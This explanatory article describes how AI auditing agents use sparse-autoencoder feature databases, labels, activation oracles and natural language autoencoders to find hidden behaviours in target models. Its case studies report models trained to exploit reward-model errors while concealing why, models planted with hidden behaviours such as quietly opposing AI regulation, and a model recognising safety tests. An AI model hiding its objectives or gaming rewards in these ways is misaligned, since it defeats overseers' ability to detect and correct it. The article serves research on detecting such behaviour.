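# How auditing agents search feature-description databases and when they trust the labels too much

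## Features, labels and the agents that read them

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate another language model, the target model, for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Some auditing agents can examine the target's internal activity as well as talk to it. One way they do this is by searching a feature database, which stores patterns in that activity, each with a short description, or label, usually written by yet another language model. For instance, an agent that suspects the target of favouring one company can search the labels for that topic. What the agent learns depends on which patterns the search returns and whether their labels are right.

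### Audits and auditing agents

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. Ordinary safety tests check behaviour, so a model that has learned what the tests reward can pass them for the wrong reasons. Researchers practise audits in auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and other groups try to find it without being told what it is.

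In Anthropic's game, the target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, it had learned that reward models score any recipe with chocolate highly, so it put chocolate in an omelette. Some human auditors listed the internal features that were active while the model behaved oddly and looked for suspicious concepts among them. When the model wrote such a recipe, features about reward-model errors were active alongside the expected cooking features.

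Anthropic's later project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gives two reasons to have language models do audits. Human audits take a great deal of time, and a person who has learned the answer can't play the same auditing game again. Many copies of an agent can start from the same state, so researchers can measure whether a given tool helps on average.

The agent forms a hypothesis about the target, calls a tool, reads the result, revises the hypothesis and repeats. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often. It then tested the target's behaviour and found that it did.

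*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) runs a simpler version of this loop on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can set the target's system prompt, talk to the target and use one additional tool. It keeps a research log and a list of candidate behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it must narrow its findings to ten predictions. A separate model then judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

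One target in the set quietly argues against the regulation of AI. In a post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent received feature labels including "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", guessed that the target had unusual opinions about regulation, and wrote probes to test this. The agent had not searched for those labels. They came from a tool that ran the target on 50 prompts the researchers had fixed in advance and took the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then removed features about syntax, along with any position whose features had no common theme. The example is therefore only indirect evidence about how agents search for labels, though it does show how one agent used the labels it was given.

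### Sparse autoencoders

At every token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, its internal activations. Single entries in that list rarely correspond to one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and their version has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

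$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one token, $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}$ is the pattern to which feature $i$ responds, and $b^{enc}_i$ is an offset. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so with a negative offset a feature stays off until the match is good enough. The decoder then rebuilds the original list from the features that are on:

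$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

$F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}^{dec}$ is another offset. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, which makes the code sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Templeton and colleagues use "activation" for the quantity inside the right-hand sum, which is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ times the length of the feature's direction.

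In a toy example of the arithmetic, the target has only two internal numbers per token and the SAE has four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four patterns with an offset of −0.5, and the decoder has no offset. The sentence is "The seller lied about the bridge", and the internal numbers are (0.1, −2.1) at "seller", (0.2, 3.0) at "lied" and (4.0, 0.8) at "bridge".

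| Feature | Invented label | "seller" | "lied" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bridges | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | falsehoods | 0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | cooking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | trade | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

At "bridge" the decoder returns (3.5, 0.3), close to the true (4.0, 0.8). The SAE produces only the numbers. The words in the second column are a reader's guess, based on the texts on which each feature is active. The guess for feature 2 fits well at "lied" but badly at "bridge", where the activation is weak.

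Real features are imprecise in the same way. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which 65% never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Whatever is in the rest has no entry in the dictionary, so a search cannot find it.

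### How a feature gets its label

People cannot read the texts behind millions of features, so language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, released a widely used pipeline for this, the software library Delphi. It works as follows:

1. Run the target model and its SAE over a text corpus and store the activations. The corpus was a ten-million-token sample of RedPajama-v2, a collection resembling the data on which language models train.
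2. For each feature, pick passages on which it is active. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Show the passages to a labelling model, in their case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the active tokens between markers and the strength of each activation listed below.
4. Keep the last line of the answer, a short description, as the label.

The instructions to the labelling model include a worked example. In it, three passages have the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked as active, and the resulting label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Labelling a million features at this level of detail costs about 200 dollars.

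Labeling can miss some features and may describe others poorly. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a typical layer were never active in the sample, leaving no passages from which to label them. The figure fell to 1% when they used a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. Because the passages are only 32 tokens long, the researchers also expect their pipeline to do poorly at describing features that depend on longer contexts.

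A label also depends on which passages the labelling model sees, and many databases show it only those that activate the feature most strongly. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest passages produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths produced a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature's activity much better. For a feature about food, however, the strongest passages produced a clear label, while the mixed sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles.

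The instructions also tell the labelling model to be concise, to ignore uninformative examples and not to list alternatives. An agent that reads the label therefore gets one interpretation, with no indication of how uncertain it is or what else the feature might represent.

### Detection and fuzzing scores

Many databases attach scores to their labels. Paulo and colleagues introduced two scores that take little compute and that later work often uses. For both, a second language model, the scorer, has to apply the label as a test.

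In detection, the scorer sees the label and five shuffled texts, some of which activate the feature. It answers 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the rest. For a label about the "tight end" position in American football, the scorer should answer 1 for a passage on the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for a passage on the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Fuzzing tests whether a feature's label identifies the tokens that activate the feature. The scorer reads texts with certain words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A sentence about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked should get a 0 even though its topic matches the label.

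For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 texts that activate it, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that do not. Labels from their pipeline had a median accuracy of about 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Fuzzing scores agreed somewhat better with human ratings than detection scores did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.59).

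The scores can differ sharply. One feature's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", had a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43. The scorer recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but such verbs appear in most English prose, so the label was little help in telling which passages activate the feature.

A high score on both tests is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the pipeline picks the non-activating texts at random. Most features are active in under 0.1% of the corpus, so random texts tend to have nothing to do with the label. The label "American football" would separate a feature's activating texts from random ones very well even if the feature responded only to mentions of one playing position. Paulo and colleagues note that random texts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context.

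Detection and fuzzing also score a label by how well it predicts activations, and a label can predict them without describing anything the feature causes. Paulo and colleagues call such scores correlational. They describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance. The feature's effect on the output is easy to describe, but the standard pipeline doesn't measure it.

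### What a database record holds

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts feature databases for many open models. Feature 12748 in one SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, has this record:

| Part of the record | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Layer 20, one of 16,384 features | Set when the SAE was built |
| Activation density | 0.459% | Measured |
| Example texts with activations | Drawn from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection | Measured |
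| Promoted output tokens | "InputTagHelper" 0.71, "aarrggbb" 0.59, "AspNetCore" 0.56, "lied" 0.55, "concealing" 0.52 | Calculated from the weights |
| Suppressed output tokens | "transfieras" −0.43, "Geschmack" −0.40, "taste" −0.38 | Calculated from the weights |
| Label by GPT-4o mini | "instances of deception and misinformation" | A model's interpretation |
| Label by Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Dishonesty, deception, or misrepresentation" | A model's interpretation |
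| Label by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | "lying, falsehoods, misrepresentation" | A model's interpretation |

Activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If it was measured on the same passages, the feature was active on roughly 14,400 tokens, and a labelling model is given only a small selection of these. One of Neuronpedia's labelling recipes gives the model 24 tokens around the strongest activation in a passage, along with the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

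The promoted tokens are those that the feature's direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's output. The calculation is exact, but later layers can change the feature's actual effect. In this record, most of the top tokens are fragments of program code, though "lied" and "concealing" also appear. The three labels agree, and none mentions the code. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate, since all three models may have worked from much the same passages.

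For comparison, a newer Neuronpedia record describes a feature from a Gemma-3-27B-IT transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. The label is "deception, lying, dishonesty", and the promoted tokens match it closely: "deception", "deceiving", "lying", "deceit" and words for lying in Hindi, Chinese and Bengali. An agent that read only the labels would have almost no reason to treat the two features differently.

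An agent can also read the rest of the record. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site's guide to these pages, every record is also available in a machine-readable format, and users can run their own text through a feature to see where it is active.

### Missed features and unwarranted trust

An agent that searches one of these databases for "deception" can miss a relevant feature. The feature's label may use other words or describe only the passages that activate it most strongly, or the feature may have no label because nothing in the corpus activated it. A search for "reputation" would probably miss the reputation feature in Gemma 2 9B, since a label written from its inputs might well not contain that word. Search recall is the share of the relevant features in the database that a search returns. The agent cannot tell from an empty result whether the target has no such feature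 or the query missed it.

The agent can also go wrong after a successful search, by trusting the returned label too much. The label may fit only some of the texts on which the feature is active. Even if it fits all of them, the agent may infer too much from it, for instance that a target with an active "deception" feature is deceiving someone. Templeton and colleagues warn against this inference about their own features, because a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. Such a feature may be active just because the target is reading a crime novel.

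The two errors need different remedies, and the remedies conflict. Broader queries and longer result lists reduce the number of missed features, but they also give the agent more labels to judge, and Sheshadri and colleagues observed that agents already have trouble telling signal from noise in tool output. Checking a label against raw activations can expose a bad description, but only for a feature that the search has returned.

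## Choosing between searching labels and retrieving features by activation

An auditing agent can look for features in three ways. In label search, it enters a word or phrase and gets back the features with the closest labels. In activation retrieval, it runs the target model on a text and gets a list of the features that activated. It can also skip the feature database and have another model describe the target's activations in words. Activation retrieval removes one reason for missing a feature, because the agent doesn't have to guess how the label is worded. But the agent still has to read the labels of the retrieved features, so it can believe a wrong one.

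### What each tool matches

A tool's name does not always show which kind of search it runs. Neuronpedia's search guide describes a tool that runs text through the model and returns the features most active on it. As of September 2025, *Accessing Features*, the API documentation from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a `search` function that instead compares a query with the text of feature labels. A separate function, `inspect`, runs text through the model.

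Neuronpedia also lets users search labels, which the site calls explanations. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, distinguishes "Search Explanations" from "Search via Inference" and introduces another tool that lists the most active features at each token.

The research organisation Transluce has a similar database for neurons, the individual units of the model's own network. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 neurons of one type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Transluce's interface, Monitor, users can search these descriptions by meaning, or start from something the model did and see descriptions of the neurons that influenced it.

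| Tool | What the agent supplies | How the tool orders or selects results |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, Search Explanations | A word or phrase | Similarity in meaning to the label |
| Neuronpedia, Search via Inference | A text | Highest activation on any token, or the sum over tokens the user selects |
| Neuronpedia, TopK Search by Token | A text and a choice of one SAE | Number of active tokens, highest activation or density |
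| Goodfire, `search` | A word or phrase | Similarity in meaning to the label |
| Goodfire, `inspect` | A conversation | Number of active tokens, or the mean, maximum or sum of activations |
| Goodfire, `contrast` | Two sets of conversations | Difference between the two sets |
| Transluce, neuron descriptions | A word or phrase | Similarity in meaning to the description |

AuditBench's SAE tool, with its 50 fixed prompts, is also a form of activation retrieval.

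### Searching the labels

An agent needs only a hypothesis to search labels. It enters a phrase such as "formal writing style", an example from Goodfire's documentation, and by default gets back the ten features with the closest labels. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions by meaning. Because label search doesn't require running the target model, the agent can look for a concept before it has seen the target do anything odd, but the results don't show whether the target uses any of these features in the behaviour under investigation.

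Whether a query finds a feature depends on which label the database kept. Choi and colleagues gave a labelling model 10 to 20 of the passages on which a neuron was most active and had it write 25 candidate descriptions. Another model then predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and they stored the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the true activations.

Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can differ a great deal. Choi and colleagues show five for one neuron. A description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Another, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08, and one about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01. A database that kept the labelling model's first description could have ended up with any of the five, so a search for "official documentation" might return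 a neuron that responds to the letters "ab".

Label search can miss a relevant feature if its label uses different words from the query. It can also return a feature whose label is wrong, because a search for "deception" matches an incorrect label about deception as well as a correct one. The agent can't treat the match as evidence that the label is right, because the search selected the feature by its label alone.

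### Retrieving features from a text

In activation retrieval, the agent supplies a text, such as an answer in which the target behaved oddly. The tool runs the target on this text, computes every feature's activation at every token and ranks the features by these activations. Because the ranking doesn't use labels, a feature about reward models can appear on the list even if the agent hasn't thought of reward models and the label describes the feature in unusual terms.

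The order depends on how the tool combines activations from different tokens. The toy sentence from the previous section, "The seller lied about the bridge", shows the difference:

| Ranking rule | "bridges" | "falsehoods" | "trade" | Feature at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation on any token | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | "bridges" |
| Sum over the three tokens | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | "bridges" |
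| Number of active tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 | "falsehoods" |
| Activation at "lied" | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | "falsehoods" |

Goodfire's `inspect` counts active tokens by default, so it would rank "falsehoods" first. Neuronpedia's Search via Inference sorts by highest activation and would rank "bridges" first. The choice matters more in longer texts, where ranking by summed activation can put a weak, persistent feature above a strong, brief one. For example, a feature with an activation of 0.3 on each of a hundred tokens has a sum of 30, while a feature that activates only once, at 3.5, has a sum of 3.5. Ranking by maximum activation would reverse their order.

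The agent can also restrict the ranking to particular tokens, but it may then learn more about the words than about their meaning. In an example from Neuronpedia, the user enters a sentence about Dickens's novel *Great Expectations* and selects only the tokens of the title. The top result is a feature that is active on the word "Great".

Filters can also hide relevant features. Neuronpedia's token-by-token search has a density threshold, which removes features that are active so often that they clutter the results. Lin used the tool to look for a feature that responds to words starting with "z". He first raised the threshold because he expected such a general feature to be active in more texts than a narrow one, such as a feature about zebras. He found a candidate that was active on all 427 Scrabble words starting with "z" that he tested. An agent that left the threshold lower might have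 missed this feature. The tool also searches only one SAE at a time, usually for one layer of the model, so an agent has to search again to find features in other layers.

Activation retrieval can miss a feature because the text does not activate it, the agent looks at the wrong token or layer, or the feature falls below the cut-off. The agent then has to find a better text or read further down the list. Rewording a query won't help, because vocabulary doesn't cause these failures.

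After retrieving features by activation, the agent still reads their labels. The sample code in Goodfire's documentation, for example, prints each feature's label next to its activation. In one of Lin's demonstrations, the top feature for a text about the Magna Carta is active on 14 tokens and is labeled "historical references". The label seems to fit, but this only weakly confirms it, because the text is also about law, England and kings, and a feature for any of these might be active on the same tokens.

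The label may also describe stronger activations than the one the agent has found. Choi and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the passages on which each neuron was most active, but they found that the behaviour they were studying sometimes depended on weaker activity, which the description might not fit. An agent that retrieved features at "bridge" in the toy sentence would see the label "falsehoods" beside an activation of only 0.3.

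The wording of labels matters again when the agent reads the list. An agent that skims a hundred labels for anything related to its hypothesis will probably pass over a relevant feature with a vague label. The effect on the investigation is much the same as if the search hadn't returned that feature.

### How auditors found the reward-model features

Human auditors used activation retrieval in the auditing game that Anthropic ran on its model with a hidden objective. The model had learned from synthetic documents that reward models make 52 particular errors. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. After an open-ended investigation, each of four teams received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

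Three teams succeeded. The best-performing team, Team 1, needed one researcher and 90 minutes to identify the training data about the errors. It ran the target on sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and read the features active on one token. The token was a poor choice, and the team inspected almost 200 features there before finding one about reward-model bias. The passages that activated this feature most came from documents describing the supposed errors. Once a team had found these documents, it could get the full list of errors by reading them or by asking the target what it knew about the subject.

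Almost 200 features is a tiny share of the dictionary's one million, but it is a long list for an agent to read carefully. Features about reward-model bias ranked 6th and 37th in one search, 7th and 11th in another, 18th in a third, and 51st in a fourth. An agent that read only the top ten entries in each search would have missed four of these six.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to rank features by their activation at one token or by the sum over many. Ranking at one token works well if the target represents the relevant concept there, but a poor choice of token can lead to a long search, as it did for Team 1. Summing over tokens avoids that choice, but features for the text's topic and format can outrank those for a concept that is active only briefly.

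The Assistant token, which marks where the model's reply begins, gave a useful short list of features without a carefully worded prompt. Eighty-three features were active on more than 90% of Assistant tokens, and two of them were relevant to the hidden objective. An agent could read all 83, even without a hypothesis. Anthropic describes the target's knowledge of reward models' preferences as built into its representation of the AI assistant, which would explain why the two relevant features were active so regularly.

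### The comparison with searching training documents

Team 1's method may have succeeded only by matching texts on the same subject. The team's prompt was about an AI with concerning behaviours, and the texts behind the feature were also about unintended behaviour in AI systems. Anthropic noticed this simpler explanation after the result had first looked like evidence that SAEs can extract knowledge that a model has but will not state.

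The researchers tested this with semantic search, which ranks training documents by how similar they are in meaning to a query. Using the same sentence about potentially concerning behaviours as the query, semantic search was as effective as the SAE at finding the documents about reward models' errors, and it needed no access to the target model's internals.

This semantic search ran over training documents, not feature labels, so the result doesn't measure how well label search works. It does weaken the case for SAEs in this audit, because an auditor with the training data could have found the same documents with an ordinary text search.

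The document search failed when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour instead of a description of the problem. Given the omelette recipe containing chocolate, it returned other recipes, which did not explain the chocolate. The SAE led from the same recipe to the features about reward-model bias, and steering experiments supported their role in the behaviour. The recipe and the documents have little in common as texts, but the target's training linked them, and activation retrieval could pick up that link.

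Even this result came from favourable conditions. The target was trained on many documents that explicitly described the errors, which Anthropic's researchers say may have made the knowledge easier to elicit by any method. When they let the target write freely from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed information about the errors. They also doubt that a real model's faults will always trace back to a small set of documents. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from a game with four teams, in which the one team that failed had no access to the training data.

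Both methods also depend on the SAE's training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes earlier experiments in which auditing agents investigated the same target. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the SAE's training data did not include the synthetic documents. An SAE trained without those documents may have no clear feature for reward-model bias, in which case neither label search nor activation retrieval can return one.

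### Descriptions written on demand

Two newer kinds of tool use a language model to describe a particular activation at a particular token, without depending on a fixed dictionary. Their descriptions only have to fit that activation, whereas a feature label has to fit every text on which the feature is active.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agent gives it one or more activations and a question, and it answers in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a target model trained to play Taboo, in which it must lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. From the target's activations, the oracle identifies both the aim of the game and the secret word.

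However, a correct answer from an oracle is hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and infers its answer from that text. The agent might then think the answer reveals something hidden inside the target, even though it could have reached the same conclusion by reading the transcript.

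The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. These oracles had only minimal training on one narrow set of questions, which probably made the problem worse. Still, a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, and an oracle can give a plausible one without reading it from the activation.

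Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) remove the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them from two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

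Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. If the description leaves out something that matters for the activation, the reconstruction gets less accurate, so training rewards the verbaliser for including it. The trained systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Unreadable text could also give a low error, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude so that they would start from ordinary prose.

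With an NLA, an agent can supply an activation without a hypothesis and get back several short passages about it. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions indicated that the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now lists NLAs alongside SAEs among the site's tools.

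NLA descriptions often make false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. One NLA, describing a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. An agent can check claims about the text by reading it, but it can't check claims about what the target believes or intends this way, so it can trust an NLA too much, just as it can a label.

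Agents can also miss things with an NLA. It produces about 500 tokens of description per activation, so covering every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and the agent has to choose where to look. To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript. In one test, the NLA detected this recognition less often than the model openly wrote about being tested. Such a remark took up only a small part of a long response, and even the descriptions at neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

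The same researchers gave auditing agents different sets of tools to investigate the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know of the original study. This time the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general data without the synthetic documents. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the target's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and found the behaviour described as a known reward-model bias. Mentions of this kind appeared most often at the Assistant token.

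SAEs did not reliably improve the results with any set of tools. In their reports, agents with an SAE mentioned features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. This comparison is not a fair test of activation retrieval in general, because an SAE trained on general data may have had no feature for that idea. The NLA, by contrast, started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained the target's knowledge of the documents.

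The agent's success depended on the choice of layer, because an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The grading also limits the result, because the researchers had changed the rules to credit evidence from the target's internals and adjusted the grader until it agreed with their own judgement of 22 reports.

Whether an NLA helped also depended on which training data the agents could search. It raised their success rate when they could search all of the target's training data, but gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining documents, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the synthetic documents almost immediately.

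### Long transcripts

Activation retrieval becomes unwieldy when the target's answer is long. An SAE with 128 active features per token produces about 45,000 activations on an answer of 351 tokens. Many of the active features are about syntax or particular words. Ranking the features shortens the list, but those at the top may still be about the wording.

Contrastive prompts are one way to narrow the list. The agent runs the target on two texts, or two sets of texts, that differ in the property it is investigating, and keeps the features whose activity differs between them. Features for grammar and topic largely drop out because they are active in both. Goodfire's `contrast` function works this way, and its example compares formal replies with pirate talk. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used contrastive prompts to isolate groups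 of relevant features, though long transcripts remained difficult to study. The method also picks up every other difference between the texts. If the odd recipes contain chocolate and the ordinary ones don't, features about chocolate will be on the list whatever causes the behaviour.

Turn-averaged SAEs change the unit of analysis. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the target's activations $x_t$ over all tokens $t$ in one turn $T$ of a conversation:

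$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

Der and colleagues then trained an SAE to reconstruct this average. Averaging tends to cancel out details specific to single tokens, while properties present throughout the turn remain. The SAE describes a turn of any length with about 128 features. An ordinary SAE, trained on single tokens, reconstructed the average less accurately, with an error of 0.355 compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE.

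In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. The researchers summed the activations of an ordinary SAE over the turn and read the labels of the top 128 features. They found features about digits and arithmetic, but none about the answer being wrong. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Summing worked better for the ordinary SAE than ranking features by their maximum activation, which captured the general character of a turn much less reliably.

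Der and colleagues chose this example by hand to illustrate the contrast, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two sets of features more broadly. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary token-level features, which often include specific words from the text. An agent that needs to know where in an answer something happened is therefore better off with token-level features.

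Turn-averaged features still have labels that Claude wrote from the 25 turns on which each feature was most active. The comparison tested descriptions of text and involved no auditing agent, so it provides only indirect evidence that these SAEs would help in an audit.

### Which route suits which question

The choice depends mainly on what the agent already has: a concept it can name, an odd answer from the target, or neither.

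| What the agent wants to find out | Suitable route | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dictionary has a feature for a concept the agent can name | Label search | The label uses other words, or is wrong |
| Which features are active during one odd answer | Activation retrieval on that answer | The feature is at another token or below the cut-off, or its label does not apply at this strength |
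| Which features are active in nearly all of the target's replies | Activation retrieval at the Assistant token, over many conversations | Most of the features have to do with ordinary conversation |
| What separates odd answers from normal ones | Contrastive prompts | The texts also differ in irrelevant ways |
| What characterises a long answer as a whole | Turn-averaged SAE | The result does not show where in the answer the property occurs |
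| What the target represents at a few tokens, when the agent has no hypothesis | Natural language autoencoder | The description contains invented details, and the agent may choose the wrong tokens |
| Whether an activation contains a particular piece of information | Activation oracle | The answer comes from the question or from reconstructed text |
| Whether training data describes a suspected fault | Search over training documents | The query resembles the behaviour and not its cause |

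## Writing queries and estimating which features they miss

In label search, the agent's query has to match descriptions that another model wrote without knowing the question. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, calls finding features for a given concept the concept-to-feature task. Labelling is the reverse task of finding a concept for a given feature.

A query can miss a feature that is in the database, and the results don't show what it missed. Information retrieval researchers have studied both problems for decades, mostly with people searching for documents.

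### How a search ranks labels

Keyword search returns the labels that contain the words of the query. When many labels match, the search can rank them by giving rare words more weight, for instance

$$w = \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In a database of 100,000 labels, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of 9.2. A word that occurs in 10,000 of them, as "references" might, has a weight of only 2.3.

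Keyword search depends on the exact wording of the label. For example, Neuronpedia gives three labels for feature 12748 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. A search for "deception" matches two of them but not the third, "lying, falsehoods, misrepresentation". If a database kept only the third label, the search would miss the feature.

Embedding search compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search scores each label by its cosine similarity to the query:

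$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \boldsymbol{\ell}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\ell}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the query's list of numbers and $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ is the label's. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. The search sorts the labels by score and returns the top $k$.

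*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a tool for exploring the features of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model has 26 layers, each with its own SAE of 16,384 features, so users also need to know which SAE to look at. The tool counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels belong to each SAE, ranks the SAEs by each count, and averages the three ranks. The shortest list captures close matches, and the longest also captures looser relationships.

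An embedding search can find a label that shares no words with the query. In an example from the documentation for OpenAlex's *Semantic Search*, which covers research papers, a query about predicting drug toxicity from molecular structure finds papers that use the term "computational toxicology" instead. OpenAlex recommends this kind of search for paragraph-length queries, but a feature label often has fewer than ten words to match.

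Embedding search misses a relevant feature when at least $k$ other labels score higher than that feature's label. A larger database contains more irrelevant labels that could score higher. A search with no minimum score always returns $k$ labels, so an agent that looks for a concept missing from the dictionary gets a full list of loosely related features.

In the following invented example, an agent suspects that a customer-service model hides faults in the products it sells. It searches for "deception" with $k = 3$:

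| Invented label | Contains "deception" | Invented similarity | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deception and misinformation" | Yes | 0.81 | Yes |
| "lying to another person" | No | 0.70 | Yes |
| "deception in animal camouflage" | Yes | 0.64 | No |
| "reassuring phrases in product support" | No | 0.22 | Yes |

Keyword search returns the labels about misinformation and camouflage. Embedding search returns those two and the label about lying. Both miss the feature for reassuring phrases, which may be the one most closely tied to what the model does.

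### The vocabulary problem

People rarely choose the same word for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, had people name things in five domains, including commands for editing text. In every domain, the chance that two people preferred the same word was below 20%. They calculated that a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations. They recommended that systems accept as many words for each object as users might try.

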